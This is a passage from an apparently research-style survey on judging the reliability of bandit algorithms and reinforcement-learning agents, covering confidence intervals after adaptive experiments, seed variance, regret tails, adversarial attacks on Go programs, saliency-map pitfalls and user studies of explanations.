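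Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, simulated two equally good arms and found that the usual intervals contained the true average less often than they should. This case matters in practice because researchers use trials to test the hypothesis that two treatments are equally good.

One remedy is to change the algorithm by multiplying the variance of each posterior by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the run. In a simulation of 10,000 steps by Halder and colleagues, the factor was about 10. The draws then depend less on small differences between the arms' records, tied arms get equal shares, and the usual intervals work. However, the algorithm tries inferior arms more often, and the limit on regret rises by up to roughly the same factor. In *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, Yan and Zhong (2026) extended the proof to any number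 of tied arms and showed that the factor can grow as slowly as the designer likes. They also found that adding a bonus to each arm's average, as UCB methods do, has the same effect.

The other remedy changes the analysis instead of the algorithm. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, explain it with an example of two identical arms. In the first half of the experiment, each arm has a selection probability of 0.5. In the second half, the arm with the higher average gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1.

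Inverse propensity scoring divides each result by its selection probability. This removes the bias, but the precision still depends on which arm happened to look better at half-time. If arm 1 looked better, each later step adds about 1.1 times the variance of a single reward (1/0.9). If it looked worse, each later step adds 10 times that variance (1/0.1), and the standard error over the whole experiment is about twice as large. The estimate therefore follows a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, so an interval based on a single bell curve doesn't fit.

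Hadad and colleagues add a second set of weights to even this out. Their estimate is

Σ hₜΓₜ / Σ hₜ,

where Γₜ is the corrected result at step t and hₜ is the new weight. Because the variance of Γₜ is roughly proportional to 1/eₜ, where eₜ is the arm's selection probability, step t contributes hₜ²/eₜ to the variance of the weighted sum. Setting hₜ to √eₜ makes this contribution 1 at every step. Steps with a probability of 0.9 get a weight of about 0.95, and steps with a probability of 0.1 get about 0.32. The variance of the sum no longer depends on which arm looked better at half-time, and in long experiments the ordinary 1.96 rule applies again. A more elaborate choice of weights gives narrower intervals.

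In simulations with three arms, the usual confidence intervals missed the true value far too often when the arms were equal or nearly so, while the reweighted intervals missed it about as often as they should. The reweighted intervals also worked for an inferior arm that was chosen in only around 50 of 100,000 tries.

Reweighting needs selection probabilities that are known, never zero and not shrinking too fast, which rules out UCB1. It also needs an end date fixed in advance. "Always-valid" intervals hold at all steps simultaneously, so an operator can use them with UCB1 and stop at any time, but they tend to be wider than necessary. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) describes reweighting and always-valid intervals as two of the three main repairs. The third is to work out the distorted distribution and build the interval from it, as Han does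 for tied arms.

*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) presents a method for putting an interval around the average reward of a whole adaptive policy. The method fits a simulator to the recorded data, runs the policy in it, and widens the interval to allow for the simulator's errors. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that when the assumed link between context and reward is wrong, popular algorithms may never settle on a policy, including LinUCB, the method behind the Yahoo news recommender. This undermines any later analysis.

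Researchers often don't check calibration. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies. Among the studies for which each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 reported how often a test detects a real effect, but only 8 of 35 measured bias and only 5 of 12 measured how often intervals contain the true value.

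### Variation between training runs

Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy or value function, adds another source of variation. The network's weights start at random values and its outputs influence the data it trains on, so chance differences early in training can affect everything that follows.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) made the problem widely known with *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that, by a statistical test, they would have appeared to come from different algorithms.

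Five runs are too few to estimate an average precisely when the spread is this large. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of five runs extends about 1.24 standard deviations in each direction, which is about 320 points for Gou and Lu's fault-free runs on the hopping task. With ten runs, it would extend about 185 points.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that conclusions based on single average scores often changed under a fuller statistical analysis. They recommend that researchers report intervals, plot the share of runs that exceed each score, and summarise results with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores before averaging. Even careful studies still commonly use few runs. Hundal and colleagues used five per game in 2025, and Gou and Lu compared their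 faulty runs with ten fault-free ones in 2026.

The interquartile mean is sensible for comparing algorithms because one extreme run can't determine the result, but it can mislead someone who wants a dependable system. Suppose six of eight runs score 90 and two fail completely, scoring 0. The interquartile mean is 90, while the ordinary mean is 67.5. A company that trains one policy and deploys it without testing it has a one-in-four chance of deploying a useless one. The plot of shares would show that a quarter of the runs failed.

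A company that has already trained its policy needs to know how much the return varies when that policy runs repeatedly. Variation between training runs no longer matters to it. An erratic training method can still produce a very consistent policy.

### Bounds on average regret and very bad runs

Theorists can prove limits on regret that hold for every problem of a certain type. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, showed that with two arms, expected regret after T steps is at most of the order of

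(ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³,

where Δ is the gap between the arms' success rates. Because ln T grows so slowly, a run of 100 million steps has only twice the first term of a run of 10,000.

A bound on expected regret limits the average over many possible runs, but an operator has only one run. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) proved that algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret must occasionally do very badly. For most continuous reward distributions, the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x. So regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare, whereas under a bell curve it would practically never occur.

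A disaster most likely happens because the best arm does badly on its first few tries and the algorithm then rarely returns to it. This is a milder form of the lock-in that traps greedy algorithms. The records of the other arms look normal, and an operator watching the run would see the algorithm settle firmly on an inferior arm.

A chart of average regret hides rare, very bad runs. *Some illustrations for this project*, from the documentation of the open-source bandit library SMPyBandits, recommends a histogram of final regret across runs instead. In its example of 100 runs, the Exp3++ algorithm appears to have had one very bad run. But a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs usually won't appear in a sample of 100.

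Designers can make large losses rarer by adding exploration, but this raises average regret. For the UCB methods that Fan and Glynn studied, doubling the amount of exploration makes the probability of a loss greater than x fall like 1/x² instead of 1/x, so a loss ten times as large becomes a hundred times as rare.

The same extra exploration gives some protection when the algorithm's assumptions are wrong. Fan and Glynn consider a UCB method that assumes a particular variance for the rewards. If the best arm's rewards vary more than that, expected regret can grow almost in proportion to the length of the run. The same can happen if successive rewards are correlated, as they might be when a news event affects a whole afternoon's visitors. The original theorem does not cover either case because its assumptions do not hold.

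### Superhuman Go programs with exploitable failures

KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go, is the best-known case of excellent average performance alongside a serious weakness. It was trained by reinforcement learning through play against itself, and in ordinary games it is far stronger than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The second program won almost every game against KataGo, although it played Go so badly that amateurs could defeat it.

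An adversarial program beat the Go program KataGo by steering the game into a rare type of position, in which KataGo failed to detect that a large group of its stones was about to be captured. The same approach worked against other top Go programs, and a strong human player learned to use it without a computer's help.

A record of ordinary games could not have revealed this weakness, because ordinary opponents almost never produced the fatal positions. The attacker produced them in nearly every game, so the 3/n bound on the failure rate doesn't hold against an opponent who looks for weaknesses.

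The weakness has proved hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on examples of the problem positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the original attack.

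How much a weakness matters depends on who chooses the situations the system faces. A program that helps students review their games can have a weakness and still be very reliable for that purpose, but a trading or security system with the same kind of weakness would face people with a reason to find it.

### Establishing reliability without explanation

All the evidence in this section comes from proofs, calculations and repeated runs, none of which requires an explanation of why a system made a particular choice. Some philosophers argue that no such explanation is needed.

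*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that regulators should require careful tests of how accurately a medical AI system performs a specific task, and restrict its use to that task, instead of insisting on an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and why lithium steadies patients' moods is still uncertain. They had good grounds for using both, because patients who took them got better. Convincing theories, meanwhile, have often supported treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

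Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, consider more generally computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that a person is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable in this sense: checks of the program and its model, agreement between different models, a history of success and failure, and the judgement of experts. A bandit's operator could make a similar case with frequency tests, comparisons between implementations, past runs and a statistician's review.

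One objection is that a learning system, unlike a drug, changes, so past tests may not cover a bandit's current policy. A defender can reply that developers can test the whole learning process in simulation, and that regret bounds already cover it. But this reply depends on whether the simulated visitors resemble the real ones, which is hard to establish when the system is meant to adapt to behaviour nobody predicted.

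It is also hard to know when a system's record still applies. London's rule to use a system only for tasks on which it has been tested assumes that someone can tell when the task has changed. The sepsis network that Gross examined relied heavily on each patient's previous dose of fluid. A hospital that knew this would want new tests before using the network alongside a different dosing routine, but one that knew only the success rate might consider the change irrelevant.

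The Go programs' winning record was misleading, which counts against relying on a history of success. But the researchers found the weakness by training an attacker, without first explaining how KataGo chooses its moves. This supports London's emphasis on testing, as long as the tests include a determined search for failures.

The final objection is that people affected by a decision may be owed more than a reliable system. A doctor could tell Beth, who received treatment B by lottery, that the trial's method is well tested and serves patients well on average. That is a good reason for the hospital to use the method, but it doesn't explain why she received B when Ana received A.

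## What can be concluded from looking at plots and heat maps

Many tools for explaining bandits and reinforcement-learning agents produce a picture and leave the conclusion to the user. Suppose a developer looks at the selection history of a bandit with two advertisements. Out of 100 showings, A has had 90 and B has had 10. She concludes that the algorithm has found a real difference between them. Her reasoning has three premises:

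1. A pattern is visible. The split is very uneven.
2. The pattern would be absent if the claim were false. Two equally good advertisements would have ended up with similar numbers of showings.
3. The pattern reflects what drives the system's behaviour. The algorithm favoured A because of A's results, not because B was unavailable for most of the run.

The picture establishes only the first of these. The second does not hold in Kalvit and Zeevi's example of two arms that always succeed, where Thompson sampling makes every split equally likely. There are 101 possible splits, and 22 of them are at least as uneven as 90–10, so two such arms produce a split this uneven about 22% of the time. If both arms always fail, a 90–10 split almost never happens. The same picture can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on the arms' success rates.

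How much a pattern supports a claim depends on how often it appears when the claim is true and how often when it is false. Suppose half of all pairs of advertisements differ, and 80% of those pairs end with a split of 90–10 or more uneven. If 22% of identical pairs also end with such a split, seeing one raises the probability of a real difference from 50% to 78%. If only 1% of identical pairs do, it raises the probability to 99%. A user cannot tell from the plot of one run how often identical pairs produce such a split.

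### The HeartSteps trial

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured this missing figure for a real system. HeartSteps was a clinical trial of a phone app for people with high blood pressure. Five times a day, the app could send a suggestion to be more active. For the first week, it sent suggestions at random with a probability of 25%. After that, a version of Thompson sampling decided whether to send one, learning separately for each of the 91 users. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps the user took in the next 30 minutes.

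After the trial, the team wanted to know whether the algorithm had personalised its suggestions. By this they meant that it had learned which action brought a user more reward in a given situation, and then kept choosing that action more often. They plotted the algorithm's forecast of the advantage of sending a suggestion, which is

(mean benefit − threshold) / standard deviation.

The mean and standard deviation describe the posterior distribution of a suggestion's benefit in the user's current situation. The threshold allows for the harm that too many messages might do later. With a mean of 0.3, a threshold of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the forecast is 1, and the app has about a 75% chance of sending a suggestion. If the forecast is zero or below, the chance is 20%, the lowest the team allowed.

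Two of the plots looked like clear successes. In the first, the algorithm appeared to have learned that the user always benefits from suggestions, since the forecasts rose above zero within a few days and stayed there for the rest of the 90 days. In the second, it appeared to have learned that the user benefits only during steady periods, since the forecasts were mostly positive when the user's step counts at that time of day had been steady over the past week and mostly negative when they had been irregular.

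To test such impressions, Ghosh and colleagues turned each pattern into a score. For the first pattern, the score is the share of days on which the user's average forecast was above zero. They counted a user as looking personalised if the score was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 met this standard.

They expected scores to gather around 0.5 if suggestions made no difference, but there is a reason to doubt this. Each day's forecast uses all the data so far, so forecasts on neighbouring days share most of their evidence and tend to stay on the same side of zero. A fair coin shows how strong this tendency can be. If someone keeps a running count of heads minus tails over a long series of tosses, the probability that the count is positive for at most a share x of the time is

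(2/π) arcsin √x.

The chance that the count spends at most 10% of the time above zero is about 20%, and the chance that it spends at least 90% of the time above zero is the same. So in about 41% of series, the count spends at least 90% of the time on one side of zero. If the forecasts behaved like this, about 26 of 63 users would look personalised even if suggestions had no effect on anyone.

The real algorithm is more complicated than a coin, so Ghosh and colleagues ran null simulations, which rerun the trial without the effect of interest. They fitted a model of each user's rewards and removed the estimated effect of suggestions. For example, if a suggestion had preceded a reward of 5.0 and its estimated effect was 0.4, the simulated reward would be about 4.6 whether or not the app sent a suggestion in the simulation. The user's locations, activity and other circumstances stayed as recorded.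 The algorithm then started again from its original prior, made new random choices and learned from the simulated rewards. Ghosh and colleagues did this 500 times for every user, producing 500 simulated trials. For patterns that involve one feature, such as how steady the user's steps had been, they removed only the part of the effect that depended on that feature.

| Impression from the plots | Users in the real trial | Simulated trials without the effect |
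|---|---|---|
| Forecast nearly always on one side of zero | 18 of 63 | About 20% had a count at least as extreme |
| Forecast nearly always above zero | 17 of 63 | None had as many |
| Forecast nearly always below zero | 1 of 63 | All had more |
| Forecast depends on how steady the user's steps have been | 39 of 60 | None had as many |
| Forecast depends on whether the user is at home or work | 7 of 12 | None had as many |
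| Forecast depends on how much the user has used the app | 4 of 43 | Practically all had as many or more |

The total of 18 is therefore weak evidence of personalisation. Splitting it by direction changes the conclusion, because 17 of the 18 users had forecasts above zero and no simulated trial produced that many. When there was no effect, simulated users who looked personalised tended to have forecasts below zero, probably because subtracting the threshold makes the forecast negative when the estimated benefit is zero. The total doesn't show this difference because it combines an unusually high count above zero with an unusually low count below zero.

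Ghosh and colleagues split the count to refine the first result, and an analyst who tries enough summaries will eventually find one that looks impressive. This result is strong enough to survive that objection. None of the 500 simulations produced 17 such users, so by the 3/n rule, chance would produce them at most about 0.6% of the time. The conclusion also held when they varied the cut-offs, whereas the result for the total of 18 changed.

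Each user's real score was also compared with the scores from that user's own simulations. For 13 of the 18 users, the simulations almost never produced a score as extreme as the real one. The other five users' scores could easily have been due to chance. A few of the 13 may be false positives, since about 3 of 63 users would land in the most extreme 5% of their simulations even if suggestions never worked.

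Plots alone did not show which patterns would hold up when tested. The HeartSteps team had expected app use to be a helpful feature, and most users' scores for it were in the same direction, as if suggestions worked better on people who had recently used the app less. One user's score was 0.037, well past the cut-off. But the simulations produced such users more often than the trial did, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the team reconsider how it defines the feature. The patterns for step counts and location looked similar in the plots, but they held up when tested.

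Looking at one or two null simulations is not enough either. For the user whose forecasts depended on steady steps, Ghosh and colleagues show two simulated runs picked at random, with scores of 0.66 and 0.088. They describe neither as interesting, but 0.088 would have met their own standard for looking personalised. The user's real score of 0 was much rarer, appearing once in 500 runs.

In these results, "chance" means only the randomness in the algorithm's choices. The simulations vary those choices and keep the recorded ups and downs in each user's activity. They also assume the reward model is right, and they rerun the algorithm as designed, although in the trial it sometimes had to fill in sensor data that arrived late. A UCB method makes no random choices, so the same procedure would produce the same run every time. For such methods, Ghosh and colleagues suggest using the randomness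 in users' behaviour instead.

### Line-up tests

A score works only for a pattern that the analyst can define. Statisticians have another test for patterns that people can see but have not put into numbers. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, named it after the police line-up. The analyst makes 19 plots from null simulations, puts the real plot among them at random, and asks someone who has not seen it to pick the plot that looks most different. If there is no effect, the real plot is of the same kind as the other 19, so the viewer has a 5% chance of picking it. A correct pick is therefore evidence of an effect at the usual 5% level.

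The HeartSteps team could have used this test by hiding the plot of a user's real forecasts among plots of 19 simulated runs for that user. The viewers would have to be outsiders, because the team already knew what the real plots looked like.

Showing the same line-up to more people adds less evidence than it seems to, because if the real plot looks odd by chance, they may all pick it. It is better to use several users' plots, each in its own line-up. If suggestions had no effect on any of five users, the probability that viewers would pick the real plot in three or more of the five line-ups would be only about 0.1%.

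The analyst must also select the real and simulated plots in the same way. Suppose she picks the most striking of 60 users' plots and hides it among 19 simulated plots chosen at random. Even if there is no effect, the most striking of all 79 plots has a 60/79, or 76%, probability of being one of her 60. The viewer would probably pick it, and the analyst would wrongly count this as a result that chance produces only 5% of the time. For a fair comparison, each of the 19 should be the most striking plot from its own simulated trial of 60 users.

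A line-up also does not show what the viewer noticed. The viewer might pick the real plot because it has a gap where the user's phone was off, which the simulated plots lack. The analyst can ask the viewer for the reason, then define a score for that feature and test it on other users.

### How a saliency map is made

Null simulations and line-ups test whether chance could have produced a pattern, but not whether the pattern reflects what drives the system's behaviour. In HeartSteps there was little doubt that it did, because the algorithm computed its probability of sending a suggestion from the forecast shown in the plot. By contrast, a neural network does not use its saliency map, which another program produces afterwards by experimenting on the network.

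The most common experiment on game-playing agents blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network on the altered image, and repeats this across the whole screen. The more the network's output changes, the brighter the program colours that patch. Suppose the network scores the actions left, stay and right at 1.0, 0.2 and 2.0. If blurring the ball lowers the score for right to 0.8, the ball gets a bright spot, while a corner that changes nothing when blurred stays dark. Saulières notes that the program usually treats pixels in groups of five to save computation. It can make one map for the agent's choice of action and another for the agent's estimate of future reward.

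Another way to make a heat map is to calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. Another is to paint over a whole object, such as an enemy, in the background colour. A method called SARFA is designed to mark only features that are specific and relevant to the action being examined.

Each of these maps correctly records an experiment on pixels, but users usually draw conclusions about ideas such as "the ball" or "aiming". Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that many different situations in a game can affect the same pixels. They add that the game would never draw a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary play.

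Researchers can check whether a map depends on what the agent has learned by replacing some of the network's trained weights with random numbers and making the map again. In the comparisons Saulières describes, the new map should differ clearly from the original. If it barely changes, the map would have looked much the same for an agent that had learned nothing. This check is the counterpart of a null simulation. A user can still misinterpret a map that passes it.

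### Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues first searched 90 papers to see how researchers use saliency maps. In 11 of them, they found a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on such maps. For all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus of attention, and for 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

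Some of the claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent in an underwater game had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and another was that an agent near the end of a race was celebrating in advance. No experiment could refute the claim about the diver unless someone first said what misunderstanding would look like in the agent's behaviour.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own on modified versions of two Atari games that let them move objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can get behind it and destroy many bricks from above. When a trained agent had partly opened a tunnel, the saliency map was bright there, which suggests the agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

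If the area were bright simply because it contained a tunnel, the brightness should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, leaving the tunnel intact. The tunnel became dimmer when they moved the wall left and brighter when they moved it right. In another test they also moved the ball and paddle, and the original pattern still did not return. The brightness therefore depended at least partly on the tunnel's position.

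This undermines the heat map as evidence that the agent aims, but it doesn't show that the agent fails to aim. Atrey and colleagues measured the map's brightness after moving the wall and did not count where the agent sent the ball. If bright areas are an unreliable guide to the agent's strategy, so are changes in brightness.

The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's character, although a person would not need it to decide where to go. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, so the score did influence the agent, as the map suggested. But the score's brightness hardly changed even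 when the agent played much worse, so it did not show how large that influence was. For object-based maps, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was at most 0.27.

The third impression was that enemies became brighter as they approached the player, as if the agent were watching for collisions. Here even the first premise failed, because the object-based maps showed no such pattern across 1,000 frames. The correlation between distance and brightness was weak for all five enemies and positive for two. Maps made by blurring did show a modest correlation in the expected direction, between −0.19 and −0.32. But when Atrey and colleagues moved enemies nearer or farther away, brightness did not change consistently, so distance was probably not the cause.

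Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. Their results show that a convincing interpretation of a saliency map can be wrong, but they studied only one type of agent on two games, so the results don't establish how often this happens.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A heat map can highlight every object that matters and still mislead. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, each player moves a paddle up and down. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) presents heat maps for agents trained to play Pong, which highlighted the ball and both paddles. A person would watch the same three objects, so the agents seemed to be playing for sensible reasons.

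Delfosse and colleagues found otherwise when they trained a more readable kind of agent. It first turns the screen into a list of objects and the distances between them, then chooses an action with a decision tree. In the example they examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The agent can still meet the ball by copying the opponent, because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%.

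Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible to test whether ordinary neural-network agents used the same shortcut. The opponent still played as before, and the ball remained visible. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they would have done so whether the agent used the paddle to plan a shot past the opponent or to work out where the ball was. They therefore don't support one explanation over the other. People probably favoured the first explanation because that is how they would play.

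The agents might have failed only because they had never seen a screen without an opponent. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This keeps all the usual objects on the screen and breaks only the link between the opponent and the approaching ball. They report that the results on both versions cast doubt on the maps. They also trained readable agents with the opponent removed from their inputs, and these agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Playing well therefore does not require watching the opponent, so the shortcut was a product of training.

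Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this test to many more games. They made changes that should make a game easier or at least no harder, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a changed version of it. Their average scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The neural-network agents did much worse on most of the changed games. Even IMPALA, the type that handled the changes best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

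These figures overstate how fragile the agents are in general, because Blüml and colleagues chose games in which most agents were already known to do worse. A fall in score shows that an agent depended on something in the original game, but not what it depended on. In Pong, researchers found a likely answer by inspecting the readable agent and confirmed it with the altered game.

Changing the environment is often an easier way to expose such shortcuts in neural-network agents than changing the agent's internal state, and it requires no access to the network. But Blüml and colleagues go too far in arguing that it is the only way, since Bush and colleagues tested what a Sokoban agent was relying on by changing its internal state.

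### Attempts to make heat maps more rigorous

Some researchers have tried to measure saliency maps rather than rely on impressions of them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how the areas that matter to an agent shift during training. One of the earlier studies it builds on found that agents' maps in Atari games gradually became more like records of where human players look, and that this change accompanied better play.

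Measurement can keep viewers from seeing a trend that does not exist, as they did with the enemies in Amidar, but it doesn't solve the problem of the misleading maps in Pong. People playing Pong look at the ball and the paddles, so those maps would probably have scored well for similarity to human gaze, which makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful.

Nobody knows the true reason for a network's choice, so a heat map can't be checked against it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes testing explanation methods on an Atari system whose workings are completely known, where a researcher could check whether a method marks the real causes of an output. A method that fails this test should not be trusted on a neural network, and one that passes could still fail there, because a network may compute its outputs very differently.

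### What visual inspection is good for

Plots and heat maps are still useful to people who develop agents, mainly because they suggest hypotheses to test. Nobody would have tested whether an Amidar agent depended on the displayed score if a heat map had not highlighted the score.

For *VISITOR*, Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) interviewed reinforcement-learning experts about their work. The experts mostly studied agents' behaviour by watching videos of them. None regularly used attribution maps, and some doubted that the maps were valid. The researchers then gave eight experts a tool that shows many runs at once as paths through a map of similar situations, alongside charts of reward.

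The experts used it to come up with ideas that a developer could test. In Breakout, six of the eight noticed that the agent sometimes narrowly missed the ball because its last move was a bad choice. Six also suggested fixing this by having the agent always take its most likely action instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities. A developer can check this by running the agent both ways and counting the misses.

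The experts were less successful when the explanation depended on a rule of the game that no single scene shows. In Seaquest, a submarine has to collect divers before it can surface to refill its oxygen. Four of the five experts who studied this game saw that refilling was a critical skill, but only two saw that it required collecting divers. Metz and colleagues therefore present the tool as a way to explore and diagnose behaviour.

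Plots can also support a firm conclusion when the pattern is itself a fault, or when a correct system could never produce it, such as a success credited to an arm that the bandit did not choose. Kalra and colleagues give an example of the first case from a neural network trained to balance a pole. Their tool, RLInspect, showed that the network's gradients, which are used to adjust its weights, had shrunk almost to zero between episodes 666 and 672. This fault is called the vanishing-gradient problem.

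Kalra and colleagues say that vanishing gradients caused a drop in performance around episodes 650 to 670. But their plots show the agent's action confidence falling from episode 650, about 16 episodes before the gradients vanished. The vanishing gradients may have made the decline worse, but they are unlikely to have started it.

Another of their conclusions fails because the pattern they cite would appear even if it were false. Two scatter plots show the situations that the agent met, divided into those used for training and those not used. Because the two clouds of points look alike, Kalra and colleagues infer that the agent has been trained effectively and can make accurate predictions. The similarity does show that the training data covered the same range of situations as the unused data, but it doesn't show what the agent learned. An agent with a learning rate of zero, which never changes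 its weights, could produce two equally similar clouds.

It is also unsafe to conclude that a system works because its plots look normal. The bandit that used one random number for both arms was faulty, yet its plots looked normal.

### Turning an impression into a test

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim based on a saliency map in the form "certain objects are bright, so the agent has learned to recognise something, which results in a certain behaviour". This makes the claim testable because the last part describes what the agent should do. For the Breakout tunnel, the objects are the bricks, the agent has learned to recognise a partly complete tunnel, and the behaviour is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

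A developer could test that claim as follows:

1. Say what would happen if the claim were false. An agent that ignores tunnels would send the ball to the same places wherever the tunnel was.
2. Choose a measure of behaviour before collecting the data. One option is the share of shots that reach the left third of the wall.
3. Change only the supposed cause. The developer saves 100 game positions, each with the tunnel on the left, and makes a copy of each with the tunnel on the right.
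4. Let the agent play from both sets and compare the results with the variation expected by chance.

The developer can test whether the agent aims at tunnels without relying on how bright the tunnel looks on a heat map. Suppose 62 of 100 shots reach the left third when the tunnel is on the left, and 58 of 100 do when it is on the right. The difference is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so this test gives the developer no reason to think the agent aims at tunnels. If only 20 did when it was on the right, the difference would be more than six standard errors, and the developer could conclude that the tunnel's position affects where the agent sends the ball.

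When the supposed cause is something the algorithm has learned about its users, the developer usually can't change it in the real world. She can remove it in a simulation, as in HeartSteps, and rerun the algorithm many times. If the model behind the simulation is doubtful, she should repeat the test with other reasonable models.

She also has to count the impressions she tests. If she runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the effects is real, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each impression at the 0.25% level. A pattern that is stronger in the real run than in all 500 null simulations narrowly meets this standard, because without a real effect, the real run would be the most extreme of the 501 only about 0.2% of the time. With 100 simulations, no pattern could meet it, because that figure would be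 about 1%.

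## How well people judge agents with the help of explanations

An accurate explanation of an agent may not help people judge it better. Testing whether it does requires a user study, in which people read or watch explanations and researchers measure the effect. Such studies are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

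The studies that exist measure different things.

| Measure | What participants do | What researchers can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate how clear or helpful the explanation is | Nothing |
| Trust | Rate how far they trust the agent | The agent's real performance, if they know it |
| Prediction | Say what the agent will do next | What it does |
| Fault detection | Say what is wrong with the agent | A known fault |
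| Comparison | Pick the better agent, or rank several | Measured performance |

Doing well on one measure doesn't imply doing well on another. A person might predict every turn a robot takes without noticing that one of them is a mistake.

### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

A high satisfaction rating means that an explanation seems clear and sensible, but not that it is true, as with the highway clips in the studies by Nashed and colleagues. Trust ratings have a further problem, because an explanation that raises people's trust in good and bad agents alike makes them worse at judging the bad ones.

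*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared satisfaction ratings with test scores in a study where an expert agent explained Social Security to people who knew little about it. The two were only weakly correlated. Participants were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but convey nothing useful. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings measure users' opinions, not how well an explanation works in practice. They would keep ratings as a complement to objective tests.

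*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) used ratings to evaluate PolicyExplainer, an interface that answers questions about an agent with diagrams. Ten computer science students compared it with text explanations. All ten preferred the diagrams and rated them 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding, while several gave up on the text. But the students decided for themselves when they had understood an explanation, and the study did not check whether they were right. PolicyExplainer also takes its explanations from a decision tree fitted to the agent's choices, so its diagrams would be wrong, though just as easy to read, wherever the tree differs from the agent.

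Some newer studies measure both participants' opinions and their performance. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) counts correct predictions separately from ratings of the explanations. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an agent's action from a readable version of its policy, and then rate their trust in agents they have watched. The paper calls the second task "trust calibration", but ratings can show calibration only if researchers compare them with how well each agent plays.

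### Judging robot plans from formal specifications

Researchers often describe formal specifications as interpretable because every symbol has a definite meaning. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, none of which had tested them on people other than the papers' own authors. Siu et al. then tested 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods.

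Each participant judged 30 cases from a simplified game of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification for blue's plans in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Participants had to choose one of three answers:

- Valid: every plan that meets the specification wins.
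- Invalid: no plan can meet it.
- Invalid: some plan meets it and still loses.

For example, a specification might require a blue agent to reach the flag by step 10, be home by step 20, and keep away from red agents for the first 10 steps. A sensible plan avoids red agents throughout and wins. But the specification is invalid because it also allows a plan that passes beside a red agent at step 15. Someone who imagined only the sensible plan would approve the specification.

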